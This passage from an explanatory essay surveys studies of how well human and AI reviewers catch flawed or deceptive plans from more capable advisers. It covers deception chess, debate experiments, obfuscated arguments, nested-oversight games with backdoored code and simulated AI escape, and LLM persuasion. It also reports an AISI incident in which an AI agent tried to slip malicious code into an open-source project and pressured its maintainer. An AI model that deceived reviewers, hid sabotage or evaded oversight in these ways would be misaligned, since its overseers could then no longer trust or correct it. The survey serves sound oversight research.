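| 40 | 87% | 0% |

The same record could come from a board that never catches a flaw or from one that catches nearly nine in ten. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces the name to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. D'Amour met the problem while advising a company that made small loans. When loan officers had approved someone an AI would have refused, the company could check its repayment records to see who was right. It had no such records for people the officers had refused but the AI would have approved, because they never received loans.

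The results of approved plans may not show how similar rejected plans would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that decision-makers may know things that the records leave out. For example, a board might turn down a plan after hearing that a supplier was close to bankruptcy, even though the written plan looks just like one it approved.

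*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a partial remedy. When several people with different standards handle similar cases, one may try a case that another would have refused. This doesn't help with plans that everyone would refuse. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using experts' consistent decisions to make up for some of the missing outcomes. That would be risky with a superhuman planner, whose best plans experts might consistently reject because none of them understood why the plans would work.

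A randomised trial can at least show which of two review procedures is better. This result comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues. D'Amour explains it for courts and lenders, and it also applies to plans. Suppose a company sends 1,000 plans at random to each of two boards, and each board rejects 400. Of the plans they approve, 60 fail at the first board and 40 at the second. Both boards received about the same number of flawed plans, so the second must have caught about 20 more. But the company still doesn't know what share of the flawed plans either board caught. If each batch contained 60 flawed plans, the first board caught none of them and the second caught a third. If each contained 440, the boards caught 86% and 91%.

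The company could narrow this range by carrying out a random sample of its rejected plans. If the board in the first example tried 10 of its 40 rejected plans and three failed, the best estimate would be that 12 of the 40 were flawed, for a detection rate of 67%. With so few trials, anything from about 40% to 80% would be plausible. No company should try plans that its reviewers rejected as potentially catastrophic, although those rejections are the ones it most needs to check.

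### Two experiments with AI plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) avoided the problem of untried plans by having an AI agent carry out its plans with simulated tools. The agent, based on GPT-3.5, planned six everyday tasks, such as booking flights. The 248 participants were in four groups: one could edit the plan, one could correct the agent at each step as it worked, one could do both, and one could do neither. Three of the original plans were good and three were faulty. One faulty plan put two currency transactions into a single step, so the agent skipped one.

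Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome. The table shows results for the group that could neither edit the plan nor correct the agent.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan (out of 5) | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
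| Alarm setting | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flight booking | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

By the researchers' ratings, this group distrusted faulty plans 14% of the time and good plans 13% of the time, so its d' was close to zero. The other groups did little better. Across all four groups, trust matched the rating in 3% to 27% of cases on tasks that began with a faulty plan, and in 75% to 97% of cases on the other tasks.

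But a plan's rating often doesn't match its result. The credit card plan had faults as written but still worked 78% of the time, and scoring by the ratings counts the people who trusted it as wrong. It counts people as right for trusting the trip plan, which got full marks but almost always led to a bad result because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. A rating covers only the plan, whereas a result also depends on whoever carries the plan out, so a board would need to consider both.

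Letting people edit the plans didn't help overall. They slightly improved the currency plan, from 2.0 to about 2.35, but made all three good plans worse. In every group, between 47% and 56% of tasks ended correctly, with no clear difference between groups. Correcting the agent as it worked did help on the trip to Japan, where correct results rose from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan.

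Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people review a plan better if they first have to answer a question about the plan. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a finished draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans had a planted flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps. One group gave a final verdict without answering any question. A second group first had to say what a step in the plan assumed, a third had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, and a fourth answered both questions.

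People accepted flawed plans most often after the what-if question and least often after the question about assumptions. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so neither question clearly worked better than asking nothing. That result is itself doubtful, because the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy in a statistical model in the paper's appendix. Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but answering both didn't significantly reduce how often they accepted flawed plans. A company therefore shouldn't judge a review procedure by how useful its reviewers say it is.

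These participants also had an advantage a board would lack, because they could read the draft each plan had produced. Of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed separately, five went to the draft first and four started with the plan.

### Research ideas before and after a hundred hours of work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the best evidence on how well experts can foresee a plan's results. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, each of which a researcher could carry out within three months. The experts didn't know whether a person or an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written each idea, and they rated the AI's ideas higher.

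Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from the topics they preferred. Of these ideas, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers ran the experiments and wrote a short paper, spending an average of 103 hours on the work. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

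| Average score (out of 10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones. On all four measures, scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas and ended up lower, but the final gaps could be due to chance.

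The first reviewers had to imagine the results and often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would deserve publication if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Later reviewers could see, for instance, that one elaborate method for making a chatbot empathetic did little better than a basic prompt for empathy.

The later reviewers noticed problems that the first ones had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements and results that might not generalise. Some of these were probably visible in the original proposals. To save time and money, the researchers also replaced human evaluation with automatic scoring in six of the AI's ideas, but in none of the human ones. The planned human evaluation had been a major reason for one idea's high excitement scores. When Si and colleagues left these six out, the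 AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas.

The early scores were also little help in picking the best ideas. The correlation between the overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be quite different, and disagreement among reviewers would pull the measured ones towards zero. Still, a board that chooses among competing plans, as Drexler proposes, would need to do much better.

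Even if the second round of reviewing was stricter, that alone is unlikely to explain why scores for the AI's ideas fell further, because the reviewers didn't know who had written each idea. A careless researcher could have spoiled a good idea, but random assignment made this about equally likely for AI and human ideas. The final scores were still opinions, formed in less than an hour on average. They also exclude what may have been one of the worst plans, because the researcher assigned to it found it too vague to carry out.

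The result gives some support to the pessimists, because experts overrated the AI's proposals more than other people's. But this AI was no better than human researchers at the task, so the study can't show how experts would rate plans that are better than any they could write themselves.

Polished writing may be part of the problem. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared research ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites. A judge shown only the text preferred the untested rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs, and letting the judge look things up didn't prevent this.

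### What each way of scoring hides

Researchers can score a review in at least five ways, and each leaves something out.

| Way of scoring | What decides the right verdict | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | What the researchers inserted | Flaws they didn't think of, and changes that did no harm |
| Execution | What happened | Luck, mistakes in carrying out the plan, and rejected plans |
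| Simulation | What happened in a model of the world | Anything the model leaves out |
| Better-informed panel | The opinion of people with more time or knowledge | Flaws that the panel also misses |
| Probability forecasts | What happened, compared with the stated odds | Rejected plans, and skill at spotting rare disasters |

Researchers can plant flaws in plans cheaply and score reviews without waiting for results, but they can be wrong about what counts as a flaw. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took plans for experiments from published machine-learning papers and used AI to write a second version of each with one added flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. AI models were then asked which version was sounder. Each pair was shown in both orders, and Claude Opus 5 chose the original both times in 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.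 When it rated each plan separately, as a real reviewer would have to, it rated the original higher in only 68.8% of the pairs tested, compared with 50% for guessing. Models often preferred the flawed version because it looked more specific or followed common practice.

People with graduate training in machine learning then checked 210 pairs. Ebadian and colleagues estimate from these verdicts that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. In most of the doubtful cases, the checkers agreed that the edit changed the experiment but not that it clearly made it worse. A perfect judge who picked each version half the time in the doubtful cases would score only about 93%. Ebadian and colleagues note that nobody can settle some of these questions on paper, and that answering them may require running both experiments.

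Ebadian and colleagues also removed pairs that were easy for the models, which lowered the scores. The models did better when they were told that one version contained a flaw. Human participants who know that a study is about finding errors may have the same advantage.

Simulation lets researchers try rejected plans as well as accepted ones, and repeat each as often as they like. This deals with both luck and selective labels, but only for problems that the simulation includes. Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX, for example, didn't simulate the sensor failure that mattered. Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. In He's television repair task, people who could correct the agent but not edit the plan matched the reference list of actions only 12% of the time, or 42% when the researchers ignored harmless extra actions.

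A panel with more time or information can judge plans that nobody has carried out, but the flaws it misses inflate the reviewers' measured detection rate. Suppose a plan has ten flaws, the reviewers catch six, and the panel finds those six and two others. The measured rate will be six out of eight, or 75%, when the true rate is 60%.

Researchers could also ask reviewers for the probability that each plan will succeed. The Brier score is the squared difference between this forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. A reviewer who gives a plan an 80% chance of success scores 0.8², or 0.64, if it fails and 0.2², or 0.04, if it succeeds. Reviewers can expect their best score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For a plan with a 70% chance of success, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while an overconfident 90% scores 0.25.

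Over many plans, the Brier score treats luck fairly, because a reviewer who gives plans an 80% chance of working should see one in five fail. But it barely rewards the ability to spot rare disasters. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plans are disastrous and that someone carries out all 1,000. A reviewer who gives every plan a 1% chance of disaster will score 0.0099 without singling out any of the ten. Another reviewer gives 14 plans, seven of them disastrous, a 50% chance of disaster and all the others 0.3%. This reviewer has found most of the disasters, but the score improves only to 0.0065. Both scores are close to the perfect score of 0, so a company that cares about catastrophes would have to examine catastrophes separately.

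### When the answer key is wrong

People who write answer keys can make mistakes even when each question has a single right answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with solutions, from experts. At first they marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in all of these cases Astra's answer was correct. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Two of the problems also left some conventions unspecified, so more than one answer could be right.

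Chandra and colleagues found these errors because Astra's answers differed from the key. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, the wrong answer could have stayed in the key.

Errors in an answer key distort a reviewer's score more as the AI improves. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, and that the AI and the key never give the same wrong answer. A perfect reviewer rejects every wrong answer from the AI and no correct ones. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, this reviewer's measured detection rate will be 90%. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer's measured rate will be 29%, because most of the answers that the key marks as errors will be correct.

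The physicists could settle each disagreement by redoing the calculation. But if a superhuman planner disagrees with the experts who wrote the answer key for a factory plan, the experts may have no calculation to redo, and they may not know which side is wrong until someone builds the factory.

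## Skilled people as stand-ins for a superhuman planner

Researchers cannot yet give reviewers a flawed plan from a superhuman planner and know that it is flawed. They can approximate this test by asking a skilled person to mislead a less skilled one. The deceiver knows much more about the task than the reviewer, as a superhuman planner would, and the researchers know who is giving bad advice because they assigned the roles.

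Chess suits this kind of test because strong players almost always beat weak ones, a computer can show afterwards which moves were good, and chess programs can give advice far beyond what any human could work out.

### Advisers that want the player to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess this way. An oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by sending messages. Before the game, a player is randomly given either a friendly oracle, which tries to help the player win, or a hostile one, which tries to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting each kind, and a hostile one is likely enough that ignoring all the advice works better than following all of it.

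The researchers would then look for how likely the adviser must be to be friendly before the player listens. If the best policy were to ignore any adviser with less than a 40% chance of being friendly, that would be a worse sign for oversight than a cut-off of 20%.

An obviously bad move would give a hostile adviser away, so it has to find moves that look good but fail several turns later. This takes a model of human psychology as well as skill at chess, because what looks good depends on how people see the board. The hostile adviser also takes a risk whenever it gives good advice to win trust, because the player may reach a position they can win alone. A friendly adviser can find it hard to be believed, because the best move can look bizarre and a hostile adviser can copy any reassurance the friendly one offers.

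Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to show when good advice can justify trusting the adviser. In a version with made-up numbers, one door hides £100, another hides £10 and the rest hide nothing. The player opens two doors, and the adviser suggests one before each choice. A friendly adviser suggests the £100 door first. A hostile adviser wouldn't do the same, because it would be giving the player £100 just to keep them from winning £10. The player can therefore safely trust an adviser whose first suggestion leads to the £100.

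If the game also has a door that costs the player £1,000 when opened second, a hostile adviser will give away £100 to be trusted with the next choice, so the player can no longer learn anything from the first suggestion. Similarly, if one bad plan could do far more harm than all the earlier plans did good, a long run of good plans can't show that the planner is honest.

### Two games of Deception Chess

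In 2023, users of the forum LessWrong tried a version with people as advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. A player called Alex, rated very roughly 800 to 900, faced a computer that Zane, the organiser, estimated at 1200 to 1300. Three advisers rated around 1500 to 1600, including Zane, discussed each move with Alex in a group chat. Zane was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make Alex lose.

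By the usual rating formula, a player rated 850 should score about 9% against an opponent rated 1250, and a player rated 1550 should score about 85%. Alex won, but he ended the game 70% confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser.

Alex compared the suggested moves, avoided positions that looked risky and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign. He didn't try to work out who was lying. He found judging moves much easier than thinking of them, which fits Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation.

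But the deceivers weren't very skilled. The one Alex trusted had planned to give honest advice until late in the game, and the computer collapsed before he could exploit that trust. Earlier, this deceiver had talked Alex out of a queen move by inventing a worry that the queen would get trapped. The deceiver believed the move was the best available, but computer analysis later showed that the worry was correct. Zane, the honest adviser, had supported the move, so the lie may have saved Alex from losing. A superhuman deceiver would be much less likely to help by accident.

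The player lost the second game. He was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on the website Chess.com. Short of time, he made a capture that one deceiver recommended and the honest adviser called a horrible blunder. He hadn't realised that two of his three advisers were lying. He couldn't follow more than a move or two ahead, so the honest adviser had to argue from general principles, which the deceivers could do just as well.

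People on the forum disagreed about whether this was a fair test, because the player had also misunderstood the notation for moves. One argued that such a player would lose even with honest advisers, and compared the game to giving a hard programming task to a grandmother who had never written code. Another replied that the confusion belonged in the experiment, because people overseeing advanced AI will also make basic mistakes and may understand the problem about as well as the grandmother understands programming. Giving the same novice three honest advisers would have shown how much of the loss was due to deception, but Zane ran only two games.

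*AI debate* (Willis, 2023) reports a quicker test, in which Willis wrote both sides of an argument about a single chess position and asked readers to choose a move. Three readers, one of them rated 2100, all chose the weaker move, though Willis said the difference between the moves was small. One had leaned towards the better move but abandoned it because the honest side's defence was too long to follow.

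In another position, the same reader could question both advisers and became 75% confident in the deceptive one, whose recommended move turned a winning position into a losing one. The reader asked about several dangers but never about the reply that refuted the move. The honest adviser was only allowed to answer questions, so it could not bring up that reply.

### Debates about stories the judge couldn't read

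A much larger experiment gave debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each question was about a science fiction story and had two possible answers. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine.

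In a debate, two people each defended a different answer. In a "consultancy", the judge heard from one consultant, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. They chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

The consultancies are closer to ordinary plan review, where one planner argues for its own plan. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The overall score of 74% implies that judges wrongly rejected about 12% of the right answers. Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a consultant:

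| Consultant | Wrong answers the judge caught | Right answers the judge rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 60% | about 12% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 26% | 1.8 |

Testing these judges only against GPT-4 would have given a miss rate of 13%, about a third of the rate against people. This is a good argument for human stand-ins, because they can expose a weakness in review before AI systems can exploit it. Part of the difference comes from the judges being more cautious with GPT-4, since they also rejected more of its right answers.

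Judges made mistakes for different reasons in consultancies and debates. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, they failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

The judges in this study knew less than the debaters only because they hadn't read the story. A board can read every page of a factory plan and still not know what the planner knows about chemistry or logistics. The judges could also tell when a debater invented a quotation, but no software can confirm a planner's claim about how a new battery coating will age.

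### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate works best when the honest side can point to the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that a dishonest debater in earlier debates about physics problems could often make this impossible. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simplified version of one of their examples uses a huge number that is the product of two different primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. To argue that the number is prime, a dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,024 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. All but one of these claims are true. The honest debater knows that one must be false, but can't say which without factoring the number.

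If the judge checks 20 of the statements at random, the chance of finding the false one is about 2%. A judge who started undecided and found no mistake should still think the argument about 49.5% likely to be flawed.

A judge could refuse to accept any argument that long, but honest arguments can be long too. A true conclusion may depend on 1,000 steps, and a dishonest opponent can always say there is probably a mistake in one of them. Honest and dishonest arguments then look much the same to the judge, who finds nothing wrong with any step they check and hears two debaters disagree about whether the argument contains an error. Barnes and Christiano thought the prime number argument would look suspicious in practice. But as far as they could tell, they could build less conspicuous ones for every physics problem they had studied, and they had no solution.

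A factory plan could have the same problem. An AI critic might have evidence that similar plans have run far over budget, but be unable to identify which of this plan's 1,000 assumptions is wrong. The board would then have to decide whether to trust a detailed plan or a critic with no specific objection to it.

Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in debates between students. Their judges could demand quotations, and the average debate took fewer than three rounds. In a discussion of the earlier work, one of the researchers pointed out that AI models might be able to use such arguments even if people aren't naturally good at them. This result is therefore little reassurance about AI models.

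### Attempts on real reviewers

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tried the idea outside the laboratory by sending deliberately flawed patches, or proposed code changes, to the people who maintain the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without telling them about the study. They submitted five patches, only three of which contained real bugs, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. A Linux Foundation board later found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

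This is less reassuring than it sounds, partly because code can fail to reach the kernel even when no reviewer spots the flaw. Even if reviewers had caught all three flawed patches, an adversary who succeeds 63% of the time would fail three times in a row about one time in 20. The study also covers only attempts that somebody disclosed. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that a real attacker wouldn't publish a paper afterwards, and that most likely nobody would ever notice the flaw.

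The maintainers were angry, and they had to recheck 435 earlier contributions linked to the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Eighty-five developers helped. In the discussion at LWN, an academic who had complained about the study argued that wasting people's time without their consent harms them, and that deceptive research needs independent approval. Another commenter thought this was an overreaction and compared the study to the fake phishing emails companies send their own staff. But a company authorises those tests, and its staff have usually accepted its rules on monitoring.

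The researchers withdrew their paper. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project. Evans and colleagues had shown with their inserted mammograms that this kind of study can be done with consent.

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into another open-source project and pressured the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a cybersecurity task, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The attempt on the open-source project, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), was the most serious case.

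AISI found no evidence that harm resulted, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. AISI also couldn't be sure that the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The incident shows that an alert reviewer can stop an AI that is trying to deceive them, but one refusal isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers would do so, especially against a more capable agent.

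### From human adversaries to stronger ones

Suppose a company hires someone to write flawed factory plans, and the board accepts 40% of them. A planner that can do everything this person can do should be able to get at least 40% of its own flawed plans past the same board, because it could use the same methods. In symbols, let q(s) be the chance that the board accepts a flawed plan when the adversary uses strategy s. Then

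max q(s) over the planner's strategies ≥ max q(s) over the person's strategies

as long as the planner's strategies include the person's. Most written tricks probably meet this condition, but some personal ones don't. A consultant can take the chair of the board to lunch.

If the board rejects all of the hired person's flawed plans, it has learned only about the tricks that person thought of. Michael and colleagues similarly say of their own results that some dishonest strategies may reliably win debates, and that their debaters may have failed to find them or given up too easily.

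The 40% miss rate in the consultancies is a reasonable lower limit for how often a more capable deceiver could fool similar judges under the same rules. The 16% error rate in the debates is neither a lower nor an upper limit, because more capable AI would strengthen both the honest and the dishonest debater. Alex's win in the first chess game is very weak evidence of how he would do against better deceivers.

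The lower limit describes how well a planner could mislead its reviewers if it tried. An honest planner might mislead them much less often than a person hired to do so, unless training on the reviewers' approvals had taught it the same methods.

A planner would also have advantages that even a very skilled person lacks. The chess deceivers had one conversation to fool one player, while a planner could test thousands of drafts on a model of the board. People can also reveal their dishonesty by hesitating, which a planner would be unlikely to do. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so Michael and colleagues hid each speech until both were ready.

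*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that people have an advantage over AI in understanding other people. One of the chess deceivers had guessed that games of social deception would be among the last things at which AI became superhuman. The researchers offered people bonuses for steering others towards right or wrong answers in an online quiz, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the same task. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew that the advice might not be helpful.

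| Adviser | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a bonus | 35% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 89% |

These averages give a d' of about 1.4 with human advisers and 1.3 with Claude. Quiz takers were almost as good at telling right advice from wrong when it came from Claude, but they were more willing to accept its advice, right or wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude expressed more conviction. Claude's influence, unlike the human advisers', faded over the ten questions as people saw more of its advice.

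Scruples may also hold human adversaries back. A volunteer may dislike lying to someone they will talk to again tomorrow, and university researchers answer to an ethics committee. Training may limit some AI systems in a similar way. Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 lied so badly partly because it was trained to be honest. If they are right, an AI's failure to deceive well when researchers tell it to doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

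In most of these studies, the reviewers also knew that someone might be lying to them, and Alex played cautiously for that reason. A board that had approved 500 good plans from the same planner would probably be less careful and might miss a deception that Alex would have caught.

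## Following detection rates from one model generation to the next

A miss rate measured against one adversary applies to only one level of skill. Researchers could instead repeat the same test whenever a stronger AI system appears, plot the results against capability, and extend the line to systems that don't exist yet. Developers have long used trends of this kind to predict how well larger models will perform. A trend in oversight might show whether review is getting worse as AI improves, and how fast, which a single figure like the Python study's 39% can't show.

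### Oversight as a game between unequal players

The most explicit attempt comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They rate the players with Elo, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

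1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins 1/(1 + 10) of the time, or one game in 11.

Each language model got one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues then related these to the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected skill at the game to stay flat among models too weak to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once models played as well as the game allows. A simple counting game showed roughly this pattern, with models improving until they found the perfect strategy.

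The four oversight games were more complicated. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | The Guard's job | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
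| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a company in a simulation | 9.4% |

A debate judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, which makes debate look far better than the rest. The other three figures are close to the 9% that the standard Elo formula gives for a 400-point gap.

These figures assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every check has to succeed. They already reflect the best available arrangement, because Engels and colleagues used whichever number of checks worked best in each game. For example, suppose Guards have a 200-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, and both sides gain a point in the game for each point of general ability. Against a Houdini 400 points more capable, a single check works 24% of the time. With two checks across gaps of 200 points, each has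 a 50% chance of working, so both work 25% of the time. With three checks, the chance that all of them work falls to 21%.

The figures are also extrapolations. The 14 models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data without leveling off. Every Guard was also a language model, so none of these numbers is a detection rate for people.

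The slopes may be more useful than the percentages for thinking about human reviewers. People don't improve when a developer releases a new model, so the Houdinis' rate of improvement matters more to them. In Wargames, the Houdinis' ratings hardly rose with general ability. In Backdoor Code they rose steeply, but only because stronger models more often wrote sabotage that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard than those from weaker models. This mildly supports the optimists, although Engels and colleagues note that many of the backdoors would be obvious to people.

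The capability gap may not be the right thing to plot. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models to win the approval of various AI judges. How badly a judge was fooled depended on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start. In one planned comparison, the judge with the bigger lead over the model it was judging was fooled 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 pairings of model and judge, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the judge's own skill from the effect of the gap. But if the judge's own skill matters most, a chart of detection against the gap will mislead anyone who uses it for a different kind of judge.

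### Judges and more persuasive debaters

In an earlier study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied how persuasive AI debaters were, using the same kind of story questions as Michael's student debates. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing.

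More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than their opponent. But the judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, and this result is more relevant to plan review.

Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments. Those results come from GPT-4-Turbo, which is far behind today's models. They also cover only one level of persuasiveness, so the trend across levels comes from the AI judges.

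Khan and colleagues did run one smaller test of weaker debaters with human judges. On a scale based on AI judges' verdicts, GPT-4-Turbo scored 141, and the weaker debaters, versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, scored 79 and −60. People judged debates less accurately with the weaker debaters, as the trend predicted. But they were about equally accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though the gap between those two on the scale was much larger than the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Khan and colleagues concluded that different things persuade people and AI judges. A trend measured with AI judges, though much cheaper to obtain, could therefore be wrong for a human board.

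Accuracy may also be the wrong score to follow. A judge who believes whatever a usually honest AI says will look better with each more knowledgeable model, without overseeing anything. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use this example to argue for measuring how much a method rewards honesty. They have an AI argue once for the true answer and once for the false one, and record how strongly the judge believes it each time. The difference is

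agent score difference = log(belief when honest) − log(belief when lying)

If the judge gives the honest AI a probability of 0.8 and the lying one 0.6, the difference in log probability is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both a probability of 1, so the difference is zero.

They forecast by plotting this difference against an AI's expected overall score, which they use as a measure of its capability. An upward slope means that the advantage of honesty grows as the AI gets better at convincing the judge. In their experiment, debate had an upward slope and consultancy had no clear trend. This was a demonstration with 100 school mathematics questions, one AI judge and five versions of AI agents, and they say it guarantees nothing about superhuman systems.

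In a one-sided method, the difference between an AI's scores for honest and false arguments can't keep rising forever, even if the upward slope is real. An AI that could convince the judge of anything would get the top score for both, so the difference would return to zero.

### The missing series with human reviewers

No published study seems to have given comparable groups of people the same detection task with successive generations of models. The closest is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), which examined 32 models, including OpenAI's from GPT-3 to GPT-4. People recruited online judged whether answers to questions about arithmetic, anagrams, geography and other subjects were correct. The paper reports how often they accepted wrong answers to easy and hard questions, but doesn't break this down by model. People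 rarely accepted wrong answers on easy additions and many of the anagrams, but did so too often nearly everywhere else.

The same study shows why a series of detection rates would be hard to interpret. Early models often failed to give a usable answer, while later ones, when they failed, usually gave a plausible wrong answer. Non-answers are easy to spot, so if researchers counted them as flawed outputs, the detection rate would have fallen from GPT-3 to GPT-4 even with equally good reviewers.

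The record is longer for recognising machine-written text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) recounts that trained evaluators recognised GPT-2's text 71.4% of the time, and that the task became difficult from GPT-3 onwards. But these results come from studies that used different people and kinds of text, and someone can recognise a machine's style without noticing its mistakes.

Researchers have run cleaner comparisons with AI reviewers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then check one another's solutions. The checkers caught a smaller share of the errors when the solver was stronger.

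Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found a similar pattern when AI raters judged answers with explanations from seven models. Explanations from the most accurate models tended to be among the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because those models' wrong answers were harder to reject. The same thing happened during the training of a single model. On one set of school mathematics problems, raters who saw the model's explanations at one stage of training rejected 72% of the wrong answers they had previously accepted. After the model had learned from preferences between answers, they rejected 60%.

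Zhu and colleagues compared the AI raters with 19 students on 40 mathematics questions and found moderate agreement. The students did slightly worse with explanations than without them. The agreement gives some reason to expect people to find stronger models' errors harder too, but it doesn't show how much harder.

### Fewer errors and a lower detection rate

The detection rate can fall even when fewer errors get through. Suppose an older model makes 20 errors in 100 outputs and reviewers catch 60% of them, while a newer model makes 5 errors in 100 outputs and reviewers catch 40%. The number of missed errors falls from 8 to 3.

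The reviewers may not have changed at all:

| | Older model's errors | Caught | Newer model's errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
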